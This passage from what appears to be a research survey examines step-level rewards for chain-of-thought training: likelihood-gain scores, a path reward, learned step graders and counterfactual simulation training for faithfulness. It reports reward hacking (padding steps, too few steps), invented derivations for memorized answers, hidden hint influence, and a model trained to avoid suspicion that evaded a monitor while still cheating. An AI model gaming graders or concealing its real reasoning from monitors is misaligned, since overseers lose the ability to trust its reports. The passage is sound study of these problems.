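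They also argued that process supervision "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", but it rewards a chain that people approve of. A model that has memorized 7 × 8 = 56 can write flawless working and get full marks on every step, even though its answer doesn't depend on any of those steps.

Human labels are expensive, and automatic ones have largely replaced them. Methods such as Math-Shepherd, as *MM-PRM* (2025) recounts, have a model finish the solution many times from each step and label the step by how often the final answer is correct. PRIME, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), derives implicit step rewards from outcome labels. These methods still credit helpful steps, but they protect much less against false ones. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 is invalid but leads to the correct answer, 1/4, every time, so Math-Shepherd's procedure would label it a good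 step.

### The likelihood gain of each step

A likelihood reward can provide step scores without any extra sampling. In *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), the score of step $k$ is the change it makes to the log-probability of the reference answer:

$$C_k = \log p(a^* \mid q, z_{\le k}) - \log p(a^* \mid q, z_{<k}),$$

where $z_{\le k}$ is the chain up to and including step $k$, and $z_{<k}$ is the chain before it. When the scores of all $T$ steps are added up, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the gain of the whole chain over answering at once:

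$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} C_k = \log p(a^* \mid q, z) - \log p(a^* \mid q).$$

Here is an invented chain for 17 × 24, where the model gives 408 a probability of 0.05 before it starts:

| Step | Probability of 408 afterwards | Step score | Step score plus all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20 × 24 = 480, which is too much." | 0.02 | −0.92 | 2.94 |
| "An odd number times an even number always ends in 8." | 0.10 | +1.61 | 3.86 |
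| "Taking away 3 × 24 = 72 leaves 408." | 0.95 | +2.25 | 2.25 |

The opening step is true, and the last step depends on it, but the scoring penalizes it because it adds a different number to the scorer's input, which lowers the probability of 408. The rule about odd and even numbers is false (3 × 4 is 12), but the scoring rewards it because this answer happens to end in 8, so the rule raises the probability fivefold.

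Adding discounted later gains to each step's score, as Yoon and colleagues do, fixes the opening step's low score. But it doesn't identify the false rule as a mistake, and that rule now has the highest score of the three. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) instead scores steps by the change in average accuracy. A step that barely changes accuracy gets part of the credit for a change within the next few steps. This helps a step whose benefit comes later, but not one that lowers accuracy first. *ETR* (2026), which rewards chains in which uncertainty falls steadily, acknowledges that a rise in uncertainty may be a sign of exploration.

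Without a discount, scoring the steps hardly changes what training favors. The last column of the table equals

$$\log p(a^* \mid q, z) - \log p(a^* \mid q, z_{<k}),$$

which is the ordinary log-probability reward minus a term that depends only on the text before step $k$. That term is the same for every way of continuing from there, so on average it has no effect on how the chain changes, much like the no-chain score in a group comparison. It may make the updates less noisy, which is a real benefit. But a step score can only favor different chains if the designers also discount, clip or rescale it.

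### Does a rising likelihood mean sound reasoning?

Yoon and colleagues offer a proof that it should. Suppose the model can see the reference answer while it writes step $z_k$. By Bayes' rule, the expected gain from the step is then

$$\mathbb{E}[C_k] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_k \mid q, a^*, z_{<k})\,\|\,p(z_k \mid q, z_{<k})\big) \ge 0.$$

They conclude that sound steps raise the likelihood on average by assuming that a capable model writes sound steps when it knows the answer. Lee and colleagues found that training on chains written with the answer known does harm, which makes this assumption doubtful. The proof would apply equally well to a rationalization.

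Training scores steps written without seeing the answer. By the same algebra, the expected gain of these steps is minus a KL divergence, so on average they should lower the answer's log-probability. But real chains often raise it, because writing down intermediate results lets a model work out what it couldn't before. The proof leaves this out by assuming that the model's probabilities already obey Bayes' rule.

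The measurements are more persuasive evidence that a step's gain in likelihood carries some information about its quality. In chains that reached the right answer, a larger share of the steps raised the likelihood of the reference answer than in chains that didn't. Among the chains with right answers, the share was also larger when GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent than when it judged it spurious. When GPT-5 compared two steps from one chain, it picked the one with the larger gain as more important more often than chance. In one example, a step that introduced the formula for the sum of a cubic equation's roots gained 4.83 nats, far more than the routine algebra around it. But these patterns hold only on average, so many false steps could still score well.

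The comparison with the reference answer is essential. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that a vision-language model's confidence in its own eventual answer rose at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

Adding the step scores to an outcome reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 49.6% to 52.6%. Almost all of the gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was about 0.4 points. Qwen3-4B also gained three points, with more of the improvement on a larger benchmark. When the researchers penalized below-average steps, training went faster at first but leveled off sooner, which they attribute to a loss of exploration. Such a penalty would discourage steps like the opening one in the table.

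*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used similar scores mainly to shorten chains. Its method, SWAP, divides a chain into steps of about 350 tokens and counts a gain only when the answer becomes more likely than at any earlier point. Most steps gained almost nothing, and only 4% gained more than 0.5 nats per answer token.

Trained with the step reward alone, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 47.7% before training. Combining the step reward with an outcome reward raised the average to 52.5%. The full method, which also penalizes excess length, reached 53.4% with chains about a third of their original length. Spreading the length penalty evenly over the steps gave the same accuracy with longer chains, so using information about which steps had raised the likelihood shortened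 the chains without improving accuracy.

A step can also look useful just because the model has had another turn to write. Like CRoS, *IG-Search* (2026), a method for models that search for documents, tests whether the content mattered. It compares the answer's likelihood after the retrieved documents with its average likelihood after random ones.

### The Path Faithfulness Reward

*P2S*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues at Zhejiang University (AAAI 2026), scores a step by how likely it makes the rest of a reference chain, rather than only the answer. The method needs no human labels. To get the reference chain, it shows the model the question and the reference answer, has it write several chains, and keeps the one that makes the reference answer most likely.

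The program then cuts the chain it wants to score into steps of equal size. Let $s_t$ be the part of the reference chain from step $t$ onwards, and let $\tilde z_{\le i}$ be a masked version of the model's chain up to step $i$. The Path Faithfulness Reward for step $i$ is

$$r(z_i) = \max_t \big[\log p(s_t \mid q, z_{\le i}) - \log p(s_t \mid q, \tilde z_{\le i})\big].$$

The last step gets the log-probability reward for the answer instead. The chain's reward is a weighted average of the step scores, with more weight on later steps.

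This could fix the problem with the opening step for 17 × 24. "20 × 24 = 480" makes 408 less likely, but it makes "taking away 3 × 24 = 72 leaves 408" much more likely, so the step scores well if the reference chain takes the same route. The false rule may score well too, because if the mask covers everything written so far, the formula credits each step with the effect of the whole text up to that point, including the good step before it.

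Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on two sets of questions with short free-form answers. The figures are average accuracies according to three judge models:

| Training | DROP (reading comprehension) | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 21.8% |
| VeriFree | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| RLPR | 67.6% | 22.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome reward | 68.4% | 22.4% |
| P2S | 70.7% | 24.3% |

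The choice of reference chain matters. When it was chosen at random, accuracy on DROP fell to 66.2%, below the 68.4% the model reached without any step scores. The method uses the log-probability reward itself to select the reference from chains written toward a known answer. A chain that asserts the answer without deriving it could therefore become the standard for all the others.

P2S uses its step scores only when every chain in the group has failed, which is a sensible way to learn from hard questions. In the paper's example, two chains both end in a wrong answer, but an early step that picks the right facts scores 0.87 and one that picks the wrong dates scores 0.12. If any chain succeeds, P2S uses the outcome reward instead, so it doesn't penalize a false step in a chain that reaches the right answer.

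Despite its name, this reward measures closeness to a reference chain, not faithfulness in the sense of whether the model's answer depends on the steps it gives. A chain can differ from the reference and still describe the model's reasoning accurately. If the reference chain computes 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 and the model actually uses 20 × 24 − 72, an accurate account may score lower than a copy of the reference method. A model can also produce steps close to the reference chain but take its answer from memory. Zhong and colleagues evaluated only the final answers and ran no test that altered a chain or planted a hint. Other papers use "faithful" in different senses, such as *FaithMed* (2026), where a faithful step is one that respects the medical evidence.

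### What learned step graders respond to

A learned step grader, or process reward model, takes the question and the steps so far and estimates whether the latest step is correct. In principle it could catch the false rule about odd and even numbers, which a likelihood gain rewards.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how changes to the input affect such models' scores. They scored 32 solutions per question, then altered the input and scored them again. Deleting the question had little effect on the scores, but changing its numbers or deleting solution steps had a large effect. When a small step grader picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% when no best solution was picked.

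They conclude that these models check whether a text is consistent rather than whether the reasoning solves the problem. The evidence for this is mixed. A solution usually repeats the important facts from the question, so a grader can often reconstruct the question from it. And if someone changes the numbers in the question, the old solution is wrong, so a good grader should change its score. The experiment does show that a grader can judge solutions mostly by checking whether the text is consistent, and a consistent text can still be a justification after the fact.

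Mang and colleagues studied what they call miracle steps, where a chain of thought makes no progress and then suddenly produces the correct answer. Graders ought to catch this failure. On problems with miracle steps, the correct answer was among the model's 64 most likely direct answers 83% of the time, compared with 63% for other kinds of flawed solutions. This suggests that the model could often produce the answer without deriving it, perhaps from memory.

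An existing 7-billion-parameter process reward model was poor at spotting right answers with flawed reasoning, with an F1 of 0.38. Mang and colleagues got 0.69 by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem and training a 4-billion-parameter model to apply it. Using these marks as the reward cut miracle steps from 175 to 50 in their evaluation. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one properly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini also judged these results, although its verdicts agreed well with human ones. This is good evidence that feedback on the reasoning can make it sounder, but weaker evidence that it makes the reasoning more faithful, because a model that remembers an answer could now write a proper derivation for it.

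Models can also learn to exploit a grader. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a grader gave each sentence +1 if the source text supported it and −1 otherwise, and the model began to write true sentences that added nothing. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports the same padding in mathematics, as well as models that exploit the reward by writing very few steps. Likelihood gains are less vulnerable to padding, since a step that adds nothing scores about zero. Requiring each step both to pass the grader and to raise the likelihood would block the false rule and the padding, but it would still penalize the opening step for 17 × 24.

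### Is it safe to reward how reasoning looks?

Step graders and marking schemes reward a chain for its content, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Some worry that a model will learn to write what the grader likes while still reaching its answers in some other way, which would make the chain less informative to a monitor. In Anwar and colleagues' Python experiment, for example, a reward for not arousing suspicion made the monitor far less accurate, while most of the programs still cheated. The miracle-step results are evidence for the other side, since putting pressure on the reasoning improved it.

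The two results are compatible if the danger depends on whether a model can earn both rewards honestly. In the Python experiment, the task reward favored cheating and the other reward favored a chain that looked innocent. In mathematics, valid working gets good marks and also leads to right answers, so the two rewards mostly favor the same behavior. The exception is problems where the model can only guess. Admitting that it guessed would get a low mark, so the model does better by inventing a derivation.

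A plain likelihood reward avoids this pressure because it depends on the chain only through the chain's effect on the answer. It gives the model no direct incentive to either hide or disclose a guess.

Scoring each step can bring back some of the pressure. One version of PACR rewards the share of steps that raise the answer's likelihood. If a model can produce the answer to 7 × 8 without intermediate steps and writes 56 at the start, the later steps can't raise the likelihood much, so the chain scores badly. A chain that revealed the answer gradually would score better, and it would hide the early jump in likelihood that TRACE looks for.

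### Rewarding chains that predict what the model would do

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, aim at faithfulness directly. Their reward asks whether a reader of the chain can predict how the model would answer a different question. Let $q'$ be an altered version of the question and $a'$ the model's actual answer to it. A second model, the simulator $g$, sees the original question, chain and answer, and the chain counts as faithful if the simulator's prediction is right:

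$$F = \mathbf{1}\{g(q, z, a, q') = a'\}.$$

In the main setting, the original question contains a hint, such as the user's opinion, and the altered version leaves it out. The chain has to say that the hint changed the answer if, and only if, it did, so a model can't score well by saying so every time. The reward also doesn't penalize following the hint, so the model gains nothing by hiding the hint's influence.

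When a chain fails the test, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the rewritten chain more likely and the original less likely. In one example, the trained model reasons that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, writes that it will adjust its answer to the user's view, and then answers that eating it was fine.

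The researchers measured success by the square root of the score that Xiong and colleagues used, so to score well a monitor has to catch influenced answers and clear the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, this measure rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor caught 87% of the influenced answers after training, up from 12% before, with less than 3% false alarms. The training also worked on kinds of hint the model hadn't seen, where the measure reached 81%. Reinforcement learning without the rewriting leveled off at about 67% and made the chains longer. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

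The method worked much better on hints that favor an answer than elsewhere. Qwen3-235B improved from 34% to 72% on those hints, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. In a second setting, another model wrote the altered questions, for example by asking about a different mixture or swapping "most" for "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points in this setting, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more consistent answers rather than better chains. Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two settings. The models seem to have learned to report certain kinds of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

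Of Jia, Benton and Easley's requirements, this training mainly improves completeness, since an influence that used to be missing now appears in the chain. It doesn't test necessity, and answers could become less dependent on the rest of the chain, as they did when the REMUL researchers rewarded hint mentions. Hase and Potts also trained without any reward for right answers, so we don't yet know whether the model would still disclose these influences if an outcome or likelihood reward were added.
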